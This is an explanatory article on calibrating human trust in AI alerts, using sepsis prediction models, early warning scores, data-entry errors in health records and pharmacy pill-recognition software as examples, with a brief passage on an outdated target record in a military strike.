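# Trust calibration in human-AI teams: how experience and data-entry errors shape confidence in an AI's alerts

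## Alerts, reliability and calibrated trust

Trust calibration is the fit between how much a person trusts an automated system and how well that system performs. It matters most in workplaces where a mistake can injure someone. Many hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to danger, and staff must decide how seriously to take each alert.

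Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail, is a common target for such software because early treatment saves lives. Suppose a nurse in an emergency department takes a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure and types them into the electronic health record. A model combines these values with laboratory results, medication records and nursing notes, which *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* lists among the usual inputs, to calculate a sepsis risk score. When the score passes a set threshold, an alert appears. Someone reads it, and a doctor decides whether to order tests, start antibiotics or do nothing.

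Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, in December 2022. Its alerts went to nurses, who judged whether to call a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, counted about 235 alerts a month. Nurses chose to notify a doctor at once for roughly 55% of them, and patients in those cases received antibiotics sooner. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% projected from earlier months. The study compared the periods before and after the launch, without randomisation, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths, so it is uncertain how much the alerts contributed to the improvement.

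People take measurements and enter the data, the software calculates a score and issues an alert, and people read the alert and act on it. Some systems also grade the alert. *Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* describes a children's emergency department where nurses record vital signs and mental state, and the screen shows a colour that goes from green to red as the total score rises.

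### How often an alert is right

An alert is a hit if the danger is present and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the danger is present and correct if it is not. How often a hospital sees each outcome depends on sensitivity (Se), the share of dangerous cases that set off an alert; specificity (Sp), the share of harmless cases that do not; and the base rate (p), the share of all monitored cases that are dangerous.

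A nurse looking at an alert needs a different figure, the chance that this alert is right. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

The top line gives the hits as a share of all patients, and the bottom line adds the false alarms to them. For example, if 4% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, then 32 of the 40 patients with sepsis set off an alert, as do 96 of the 960 without it. The staff therefore see 128 alerts, of which 32 are correct, so the PPV is 25%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients with no alert who do not have sepsis, which here is 864 of 872, or about 99%.

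The same system therefore deserves different trust when an alert sounds and when none does. Both figures should be compared with how common sepsis is among these patients. Although an alert is wrong three times in four, it raises a patient's odds of sepsis eightfold, from 1:24 to 1:3. The absence of an alert is right 99% of the time, but 96% of these patients don't have sepsis anyway, and the system misses 8 of the 40 who do.

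The PPV is lower when the event being detected is rarer. The same system would have a PPV of about 7% at a base rate of 1%, and about 67% at a base rate of 20%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that as a disease becomes more common, the PPV rises and the NPV falls, while sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable. Similarly, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings will be true, even if the alarm detects most dangers and seldom misfires.

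Real hospitals come close to the worked example. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that 731 US hospitals were using in August 2025. The study examined 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and set each system's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without first tuning it to local patients.

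| Setting | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4% | 80% | 90% | 25% | 99% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 60% | 94% | 25% | 99% |
| Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% | 98% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 60% | 88% | 26% | 97% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% | 99% |
| Tufts | 3.3% | 62% | 87.6% | 14.5% | 98.5% |

The base rate explains only part of this variation. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis but a higher PPV, because its specificity was much higher. At Tufts, sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but alerts on the older patients were right less often (13.7% against 22.9%) because specificity was lower for them (67.8% against 99.2%). The textbook rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in these hospitals they varied with the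 patient population.

The rate of false alerts also depends on whether one counts patients or predictions. The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 for every true one, a PPV of about 4%. Staff who see alerts one at a time would experience a PPV closer to 4%.

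Hospitals can usually raise the PPV by raising the alert threshold, but they then miss more cases. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites a model by Giannini and colleagues with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, and one by Yang and colleagues with a specificity of 64% and a sensitivity of 90%. At a base rate of 4%, the Giannini model would have a PPV of about 35% and miss three-quarters of sepsis cases, while the Yang model would have a PPV of about 9% and miss one case in ten. Better modelling can reduce this trade-off. TREWS, a sepsis system in use at five US hospitals, allows for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives its sensitivity as 82%, with clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The clinicians saw the alert before judging the case, so the 38% is not strictly comparable with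 the PPVs in the table.

A system's reliability is how often its output is right on the data it receives in actual use. Testing on clean records can overstate reliability, because a mistyped or late value may cause the system to miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm for a healthy one.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

Reliability is a property of a system in its setting, whereas trust is a person's attitude toward that system. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review and still the standard account, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, adopts the same definition for medicine. Vulnerability is essential to this definition because a doctor who has nothing to lose if the software fails has no need to trust it.

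Reliance means acting on the system's output. With an alerting system, it takes two forms. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance on silence means leaving a case unchecked because no alert has sounded.

According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. People can also act on alerts they don't trust. A nurse may call the doctor after every alert because hospital rules require it, while believing none of them. For this reason, Browne and colleagues caution against inferring trust from any single behaviour, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional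 Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers largely measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system. One is calibration, which concerns the level of trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which they call distrust. They graph capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. The graph needs a common scale for both axes, but trust has no natural unit. For alerts, probability is a convenient scale, because a person's estimate of the chance that an alert is right can be compared directly with the PPV.

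Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If alerts with scores just above the threshold are right 10% of the time and those with the highest scores are right 60% of the time, a doctor who gives the weak alerts a 30% chance of being right and the strong ones 35% has poor resolution. The doctor's estimates may be about right on average, but they are little help in choosing which patient to see first.

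Lee and See use "specificity" to mean the degree to which trust attaches to a part of the system or to a situation, rather than to the system as a whole. This is unrelated to the statistical rate of the same name. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to its own record. In the worked example, the system gives the right result for 896 of 1,000 patients. A nurse who hears that it is "90% accurate" and trusts it to that degree is right about the system overall, but greatly overtrusts its alerts and slightly undertrusts the absence of an alert. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to lawyers, who should verify AI output in proportion to the task and the tool, and so need to know where a tool is strong and weak.

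Temporal specificity means that trust changes as a system's capability changes from moment to moment. For example, the developer of the Epic sepsis model recommends excluding scores from the first hour of a visit if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. A nurse whose trust had high temporal specificity would not be reassured by the absence of an alert in that first hour, but would give it more weight once the blood count arrived.

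### When an alert is worth acting on

Calibrated trust does not mean obeying alerts in proportion to their accuracy. A doctor who knows that a quarter of alerts are right might be tempted to respond to a quarter of them, and this is a poor policy. Let the benefit be what a check gains in a true case, and the cost what it wastes in a false one. Acting on an alert pays when

PPV × benefit > (1 − PPV) × cost

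With a PPV of 25%, checking alerts is worthwhile only if the benefit of checking a true alert is more than three times the burden of checking a false one. If it is ten times the burden, checking all 128 alerts in the worked example gains 320 units from the true alerts and loses 96 on the false ones, for a net gain of 224. Checking a random quarter of them gains 56, and ignoring them all gains nothing. If the benefit were only twice the burden, checking every alert would lose 32 units and ignoring them all would be best. Checking a random selection is never better than both checking all the alerts and ignoring them all, so checking only some makes sense only when the doctor has further evidence about the patients, such as a harmless explanation for an abnormal value.

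Medical decision theory derives the same rule from a patient's choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Each possible response to an alert has its own benefits and drawbacks, so the same alert can justify a minor action but not a drastic one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives separate thresholds for testing and for treating without further tests. The doctor should test when the probability of disease lies between the two. An alert with a PPV of 25% may well warrant a bedside visit and a blood test but not a risky treatment.

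The same rule applies when there is no alert. In the worked example, 8 of the 872 patients without an alert have sepsis, so an extra check on one of them is worthwhile only if its benefit is more than 108 times its cost. When the benefit-to-cost ratio is between 3 and 108, it makes sense to give the extra check only to patients with alerts. Below 3, the alerts are not worth answering, and above 108, every patient needs the check, so the alert no longer helps decide whom to check.

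An alert's benefit includes only what it adds to the team's own judgment, so even a correct alert gains almost nothing if the team is already treating the patient for sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts came before the first sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis themselves, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the health system, so the alerts could still help. They also found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. Over that period, responding is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct alert is more than 20 to 34 times the burden of a false one.

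### Harm from overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust leads people to rely on a system when it fails. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

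Experiments show that people can find it hard to recover from an AI's wrong output. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people worked on reasoning problems while seeing an AI's predictions. Those who also saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84% of the correct predictions but recovered from only 16% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's predicted probabilities agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%, though the differences between the forms of support were not statistically significant. Overtrust may not explain the whole gap between agreement and recovery, because people who cannot solve a problem alone may be unable to spot the AI's mistake.

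Undertrust can lead people to ignore correct warnings. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. When clinicians ignore a correct sepsis alert, patients may die as a result. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reviews a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap.

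## How data-entry errors become wrong alerts

A sepsis model calculates its score only from the patient's record. If a nurse counts 18 breaths a minute but types 28, the software can do every calculation correctly and still raise a false alarm. A data-entry error is a value that is wrong, missing, late, outdated or filed under the wrong patient when the software reads it. Even a correct entry can become an error later, such as an allergy recorded ten years ago that is still on the record after the patient has outgrown it.

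### Kinds of error

The most familiar data-entry errors are wrong digits and wrong units. Australian hospitals measure blood glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, so a reading of 9.2 in Australia is about 165 in the United States. A difference that large is easy to spot, but a child's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms is harder to catch because 40 is believable in either unit.

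A correct value can also end up in the wrong patient's record. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, conducted 17 interviews and observed six users at a Dutch hospital that had adopted an electronic record more than two years earlier. One nurse described detaching the barcode scanner from its computer trolley at night so the trolley's noise would not wake patients. Away from the screen, the nurse would miss any warning after scanning the wrong infusion bag or the wrong patient. A reading entered for the wrong patient leaves a gap in one record and puts a stranger's value in another.

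Staff may also leave a value out or enter it late. A physician at the Dutch hospital said that some departments order antibiotics without entering an end date, so the drug stays on the record after the patient has probably stopped taking it. Delay is hard to avoid in emergencies. In *Designing Interactive Alerts to Improve Recognition of Critical Events in Medical Emergencies*, Mastrianni, Sarcevic and colleagues cite research on children's trauma care in which staff documented only 8% of spoken reports within a minute.

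Outdated allergy records can trigger many alerts. Prescribing software warns doctors when they order a drug that matches or resembles one on the patient's allergy list. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Many of these patients can probably tolerate the drug, although the study inferred this from administration records alone. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, so the number of alerts also depends on how broadly the software matches drugs.

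Staff sometimes knowingly enter a false value because the software requires one to continue. A physician told Boonstra and colleagues about a prompt that blocked all prescribing until new data was entered, even though an identical prompt had appeared four weeks earlier. The physician said, "you are just going to make it up". A nurse who emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm recorded the time as 9.59 pm because the system closed each day's record at 10 pm. Only these two staff members described entering false data, and interviews cannot show how common the practice is. An invented value is worse for an alerting system than a blank one, because software can at least recognise a blank.

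### One patient and two typing errors

A single entry can create or remove an alert in an early warning score, which converts vital signs into points and adds them up. The Royal College of Physicians in London published a widely used version, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), in 2017. It gives between 0 and 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and 2 more if the patient is on oxygen. A total of 5 or more should bring an urgent review, and 7 or more an emergency response.

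Suppose a nurse takes a patient's vital signs in the morning and again in the evening. The patient is breathing ordinary air. The table gives the points in brackets.

| | Morning, correct | Morning, one error | Evening, correct | Evening, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | **28 (3)** | 26 (3) | **16 (0)** |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0) | 96% (0) | 96% (0) | 96% (0) |
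| Systolic blood pressure | 122 (0) | 122 (0) | 116 (0) | 116 (0) |
| Pulse | 94 (1) | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 104 (1) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.2 (1) | 38.2 (1) | 38.6 (1) | 38.6 (1) |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the morning, the patient has a slight fever and a slightly fast pulse, for a total score of 2, which requires no urgent review. Typing the breathing rate as 28 instead of 18 adds 3 points and produces a false alarm. By evening, the patient is breathing much faster and needs a review, but typing 16 instead of 26 removes 3 points, so no alert appears. The total matches the correct morning total, so a doctor looking at the chart would conclude that the patient was stable.

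The size of a data-entry error doesn't reliably predict its effect. NEWS2 gives no points for any breathing rate from 12 to 20, so typing 13 instead of 19 doesn't change the score, but typing 21 instead of 20 adds 2 points. An error matters most when it moves a value into another scoring band and the patient's total is already close to the alert threshold.

### Measured error rates

Entry errors are hard to measure because the record is usually the only evidence of the true value. For some months in 2019 and 2020, the Royal Melbourne Hospital had a second record of glucose readings. Its new meters sent each reading automatically to a server, but the hospital had not yet introduced electronic records, so nurses still copied readings by hand onto the paper charts that guided treatment. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared the charts with the server's data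 for 250 admissions over two months. It also checked readings of ketones, acids that can build up dangerously in people with diabetes.

| | Readings | Missing from chart | Wrong on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose value | 4,391 | 7.4% | 13% |
| Time of glucose reading | 4,391 | 7.5% | 36% (by more than 5 minutes) |
| Ketone value | 378 | 41% | 8% of those recorded |

About half of the wrong glucose values, or 7% of all readings, were off by at least 0.4 mmol/L, which Hazara and colleagues considered large enough to affect treatment. A third of the wrong times were off by more than 15 minutes. Nurses often had to fill in the charts later because another team had taken them, which may explain why times were wrong more often than values. All 153 ketone readings missing from the charts were normal, and nurses had taken 151 of them while the patient's glucose was high, so they had probably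 checked for a complication, found none and written nothing down.

The study covered one hospital and did not check whether any error harmed a patient. The earlier studies it cites, from intensive care units and outpatient clinics, mostly found that between 3% and 8% of values were wrong, a lower share than in this study. The share of wrong alerts would be smaller than the share of wrong values. For example, if an alert sounds when glucose falls below 4.0, copying 4.2 as 3.8 causes a false alarm, but copying 9.2 as 9.6 has no effect.

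*'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) counted missed and false alerts on an Oxford ward for patients recovering from surgery. Staff wrote down five vital signs, assigned points to each and added up the points. A set of observations counted as an alert if any one sign scored 3 or the total reached 4. The researchers recalculated the scores for 16,795 sets from 200 patients. Of the 1,554 sets that should have produced an alert, staff recorded no alerting score for 33%. Of the 1,273 sets that staff scored as alerts, 18% did not meet the rule.

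The errors were most common when patients began to deteriorate. After three or more totals of 0 in a row, staff incorrectly scored 55% of the first sets that broke the run, compared with 3% of sets during the run. Incomplete sets were twice as likely as complete ones to contain values that warranted an alert (15.1% against 7.6%), and staff were more likely to miss the alert (39% against 30%).

Clifton and colleagues suspect that some of these errors reflected good judgment. When staff failed to record a warranted alert on a complete set, the next set was below the threshold 73% of the time, compared with 46% after an alert they had scored correctly. When they recorded an unwarranted alert, the next set warranted one 15% of the time, compared with 4% after a correctly scored set with no alert. The researchers conclude that nurses noticed patients improving or deteriorating before the change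 showed in the score. Part of the pattern may instead arise because scoring mistakes are most likely to change the result for patients near the threshold, who often cross it by the next set anyway. The comparison did not adjust for how close each patient was to the threshold.

Most of these mistakes disappear when software adds up the points. Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues (*AutoPEWS*, 2020) ran an automated score in the background at a children's hospital in Colorado while nurses kept calculating the same kind of score by hand. They collected 23,514 scores from 5,384 children and checked the part that depends on breathing. The nurses' score was at least as high as the documented breathing rate required in 86% of cases, and the automated score was in 99.97%. The seven apparent failures of the automated score came from how the researchers rounded the children's ages.

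Despite this, the automated score was not detectably better at predicting which children would need the emergency team. The area under the curve is the chance that a child who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, and the difference between the two scores on this measure was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Staff could see only the manual score and may have prevented some emergencies by acting on it, which would make that score look less predictive than it was. Nurses' worry may also have made the manual scores more informative, as Clifton and colleagues suggest.

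The two teams disagree about whether a nurse's worry should count toward the score. Clifton and colleagues propose giving it points, so that automation does not discard what nurses know. Lockwood and colleagues argue that the score should warn staff before they are worried, which it cannot do if it rises only when the nurse is already concerned. Hospitals could keep both kinds of information by having software calculate the score and asking nurses to record their concern separately. Neither study tested whether the vital signs were right, and software will calculate a score even if the breathing rate was mistyped.

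### The effect on the positive predictive value

The worked example of 1,000 patients, 40 of them with sepsis, produced 32 correct alerts and 96 false alarms, a PPV of 25%. Now suppose that 2% of the records of patients without sepsis contain an error that always triggers an alert, and that errors never affect the patients who have sepsis. About 19 of the 960 patients without sepsis then have such an error. Two of them would have set off a false alarm anyway, so the errors add about 17 false alarms:

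False alarms = 96 + (0.02 × 960 × 0.90) ≈ 113

PPV = 32 / (32 + 113) ≈ 22%

The model's specificity would still be 90% on clean records, but entry errors lower it to 88.2% in actual use. About 15% of the false alarms now occur only because of these errors. Checking an alert is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of checking a true one is more than 3.5 times the burden of checking a false one, up from 3 times.

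The same errors do more damage to a system that rarely raises false alarms. For the highly specific model by Giannini and colleagues, errors in 2% of healthy patients' records would reduce the PPV from about 35% to about 21%, and half of its false alarms would come from data-entry errors. A hospital that buys a more specific model without improving its records may therefore benefit much less than it expects.

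The assumed 2% is close to the rate in Oxford, where staff recorded an unwarranted alert for 1.5% of the sets that should not have had one. The assumption that errors never affect true cases is much too optimistic for a score calculated by hand. If staff in the worked example missed a third of the warranted alerts, as staff did in Oxford, correct alerts would fall from 32 to 21 and the PPV to about 16%. Automatic calculation would prevent most of that loss. It would not prevent an error like the one in the patient's evening chart, and staff might not discover that error because they would have no alert to investigate.

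### Why learned models react differently

In a score table such as NEWS2, the effect of an error is limited and easy to trace. A wrong breathing rate can change the total by at most 3 points, and anyone can redo the sum. A learned model combines its inputs using patterns derived from past records rather than a fixed table of points, and a single wrong entry can affect several inputs at once.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Boussina and colleagues evaluated in San Diego. For each of 34 vital signs and laboratory values, the model uses the latest reading, the recent trend, the average over the previous 72 hours and the time since the last measurement. A mistyped temperature can distort the reading, the trend and the average, and the average can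 stay wrong for three days unless someone corrects the record. If staff enter several readings within an hour, the model takes the median, which limits the influence of a single bad one.

Missing values affect the estimate too. When there is no new reading, COMPOSER keeps the old one, and when there has never been a reading, it substitutes an average. A deteriorating patient whom nobody has measured recently can therefore look stable, and an untested patient can look ordinary. To allow for the age of each reading, the model multiplies it by a weight:

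weight = 2 / (1 + exp(α² × hours since measurement / 24))

The model learns a separate value of α for each kind of measurement. A new reading has a weight of 1. When α is 1, its value at the start of training, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.09 after three days. COMPOSER expresses each reading as a distance from the average, so a shrinking weight pulls the reading towards the average, and a fever gradually disappears from the calculation if nobody takes the patient's temperature again. An omitted reading could therefore matter a great deal to this part of the model. Recording the time wrongly by 15 minutes changes the weight by only about half a percent, so the most common error in Melbourne would hardly matter here.

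Gaps in a record also carry information, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. A model can learn to treat a test as a sign of illness and a missing test as a sign of health. A model trained on the Melbourne charts would probably learn that a patient with high glucose and no ketone value has normal ketones. Once the hospital connected its meters directly to the electronic record, a blank would mean that nobody had done the test, so the more complete data could make the model less accurate until its developers retrained it.

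Shashikumar and colleagues designed the weighting to stop COMPOSER from relying on how often staff take measurements, since this varies between hospitals. They still warn that a patient with unusually sparse data and no obvious signs of sepsis may get a low score, which could give staff false confidence.

### Preventing errors at entry

Sending readings directly from devices to the record removes the copying step, and Hazara and colleagues recommend it wherever hospitals can afford it. The nurse still has to identify the patient on the device, so a correct reading can reach the wrong record. Many hospitals also return to manual entry when a system fails or a device has no connection to the record.

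A plausibility check prompts staff to confirm a value that looks wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which nurses recorded temperatures more accurately after software flagged unusually low readings and prompted them to measure again. Such checks work well for impossible values, such as a temperature of 98.6 in a Celsius field. But both errors in the patient's chart would pass a simple range check, because people do breathe 16 or 28 times a minute. A check against the previous reading would catch the morning error, but in the evening it would flag the true jump from 18 to 26 and accept the false 16.

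Software can also prompt staff for missing values. Prompts are clearly needed in trauma care, where a team may have only minutes to treat an injured child and the software depends on someone recording what the team has done. *Transitioning Cognitive Aids into Decision Support Platforms* (2023) examined how a digital checklist for such teams could support alerts about treatment delays. The researchers concluded that staff must enter patient information promptly, accurately and in a standard form, and record each task's progress accurately. They designed a form for information from before the child's arrival and a slider for tasks with several steps, because a tick box would be too crude for these.

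Mastrianni and colleagues had already tested prompts for undocumented vital signs on a tablet checklist that the team leader fills in during treatment. If any of four vital signs was still unticked 3.5 minutes after the leader completed the first task in the initial examination, its field began to pulse. At 5 minutes, a message dropped down from the top of the screen. Leaders documented 57% of vital signs within 5 minutes in 351 cases from the two years before the prompts were introduced, and 81% in 95 cases from the four months after.

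Much of this improvement came before a prompt could have appeared, since documentation by 3.5 minutes also rose, from 47% to 72%. Leaders may have learned to enter values early to avoid the prompts. The study had no comparison hospital, and only 10 leaders used the checklist in the later period, down from 36 in the earlier one, so differences between leaders may also have contributed. Documentation of checklist items without prompts did not rise similarly, which makes a general improvement in record-keeping less likely.

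The prompts worked best when the leader was already using the tablet. Video recordings of 32 cases with prompts showed that leaders who were ticking off tasks or taking notes filled in 88% of the missing vital signs, with a median delay of 56 seconds. In the three cases where the leader was not holding the tablet, 56% were filled in, with a median delay of 10.5 minutes. A leader could also clear a prompt by ticking the box without entering a number. The study did not measure whether the entered values were correct.

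Prompts can fail almost completely when they reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed prompts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. A prompt to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. They also overrode 98% of prompts about unverified allergies and 96% of those about incomplete transfusion records. An expert panel found that doctors often received the medication and allergy prompts before a pharmacist or nurse had finished that work, and that the transfusion prompt called for documentation staff could not complete at the time.

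The review picked out these prompts because staff overrode them so often, so they are not typical, but the remaining alerts still had an average override rate of 75%. The trauma prompts had the advantage of each appearing at most once in a case, going to the person responsible for the checklist and asking for a number that was usually on a monitor in the room. Making a field compulsory would stop staff from ignoring a prompt, but it would also encourage the invented values that Boonstra and colleagues heard about.

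### Models that withhold a score

Some errors will get past every check at entry, so COMPOSER also tests whether a record resembles the data it learned from. It stores one set of examples from patients with sepsis and another from patients without it. For each new hour of data, the model calculates the share of examples in each set that are at least as unusual as the new record. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, it labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

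Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on more than six million hourly records from two US health systems. It withheld a score for about 20% of the hours from patients without sepsis and 8% of the hours from patients with it. In a typical group, the model withheld every score from around the onset of sepsis for only about 1% of the patients who developed it.

In intensive care at a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network, a reduction of about 85%. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from withholding scores, because COMPOSER also weighted readings by how old they were and the simpler network did not. There is also doubt because the reported PPVs were 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network, a much smaller difference than such a large fall in false alarms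 should produce.

Some of the hours that COMPOSER rejects come from patients with rare but correctly recorded conditions, and the reported rates do not separate these from errors. The method is also weak against errors that look normal. The false breathing rate of 16 would make the patient's evening record look more typical, so the model would be less likely to withhold a score.

Hospitals must also decide what to show staff when there is no score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. If the screen shows no alert in either case, a nurse cannot tell whether the model assessed the patient as low risk or made no assessment. The researchers suggest dividing indeterminate cases into categories, so that a record with many gaps could lead to a recommendation for more laboratory tests.

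A second source of information can help with uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a language model analyses the clinical notes of patients whose scores are close to the alert threshold. The model checks the notes for evidence of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and adding this step reduced false alarms. Notes may contradict a mistyped number, but they can also contain human errors and may be incomplete when the model analyses them.

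### An outdated record outside medicine

Correcting an outdated record helps only if the correction reaches the people and software that use the record. On 28 February 2026, a US air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The site had been listed as a military facility for years. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, American analysts had noticed by 2019 that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

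The same summary reports that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Palantir's intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

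The AI's role remains unclear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, and the retired US general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. EconoTimes reported that, as of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

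## When the AI checks work a person has already got wrong

In a pharmacy, an AI can examine a person's work directly, whereas software that reads a mistyped breathing rate cannot check the number against the patient. After a pharmacist fills a bottle, a camera photographs the pills inside, and image-recognition software identifies the drug and compares it with the prescription. The software can catch a mistake that the pharmacist has not noticed, but it can also misidentify the pills and approve a bottle that contains the wrong drug.

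Pharmacists normally make this check by eye. Verification takes 30% to 48% of their time, and errors still occur in 1.5% of prescriptions, according to research cited in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, an average US community pharmacy, which dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, would make about 18 errors a week.

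### Five combinations of fill and recognition

In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) imagine a pharmacist filling a prescription for drug X. The bottle may contain X or, by mistake, drug Z, and the software may identify the pills correctly or confuse them with another drug.

| Drug in the bottle | Drug the AI recognises | AI's advice | Result |
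|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Approve | Correct approval |
| X | Y | Reject | False alarm |
| Z | Z | Reject | Correct alert |
| Z | Y | Reject | Correct alert for the wrong reason |
| Z | X | Approve | Incorrect reassurance |

A sepsis alert has four possible outcomes, because it either sounds or stays silent and the patient either has sepsis or doesn't. Pill-recognition software names one of many drugs, which makes a fifth outcome possible. Suppose a prescription calls for drug X, but the bottle was filled with drug Z. If the software mistakes Z for drug Y, it has misidentified the pills but still gives the right advice, since neither drug is X.

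Incorrect reassurance is the dangerous combination because the AI's error hides the person's. A pharmacist who has mistakenly put drug Z in the bottle believes it contains drug X. Any alert, even one that names the wrong drug, gives the pharmacist a reason to look again, but an approval suggests there is no need. Kim and colleagues compare this to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs when the holes line up.

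How often a wrong bottle gets past both the pharmacist and the software depends on whether they miss the same bottles. If the pharmacist accepts 10% of all wrong bottles, the software approves 8%, and their errors are unrelated, 0.8% will get past both. The figure will be higher if both tend to miss the same look-alike pills.

### Incorrect reassurance in a student experiment

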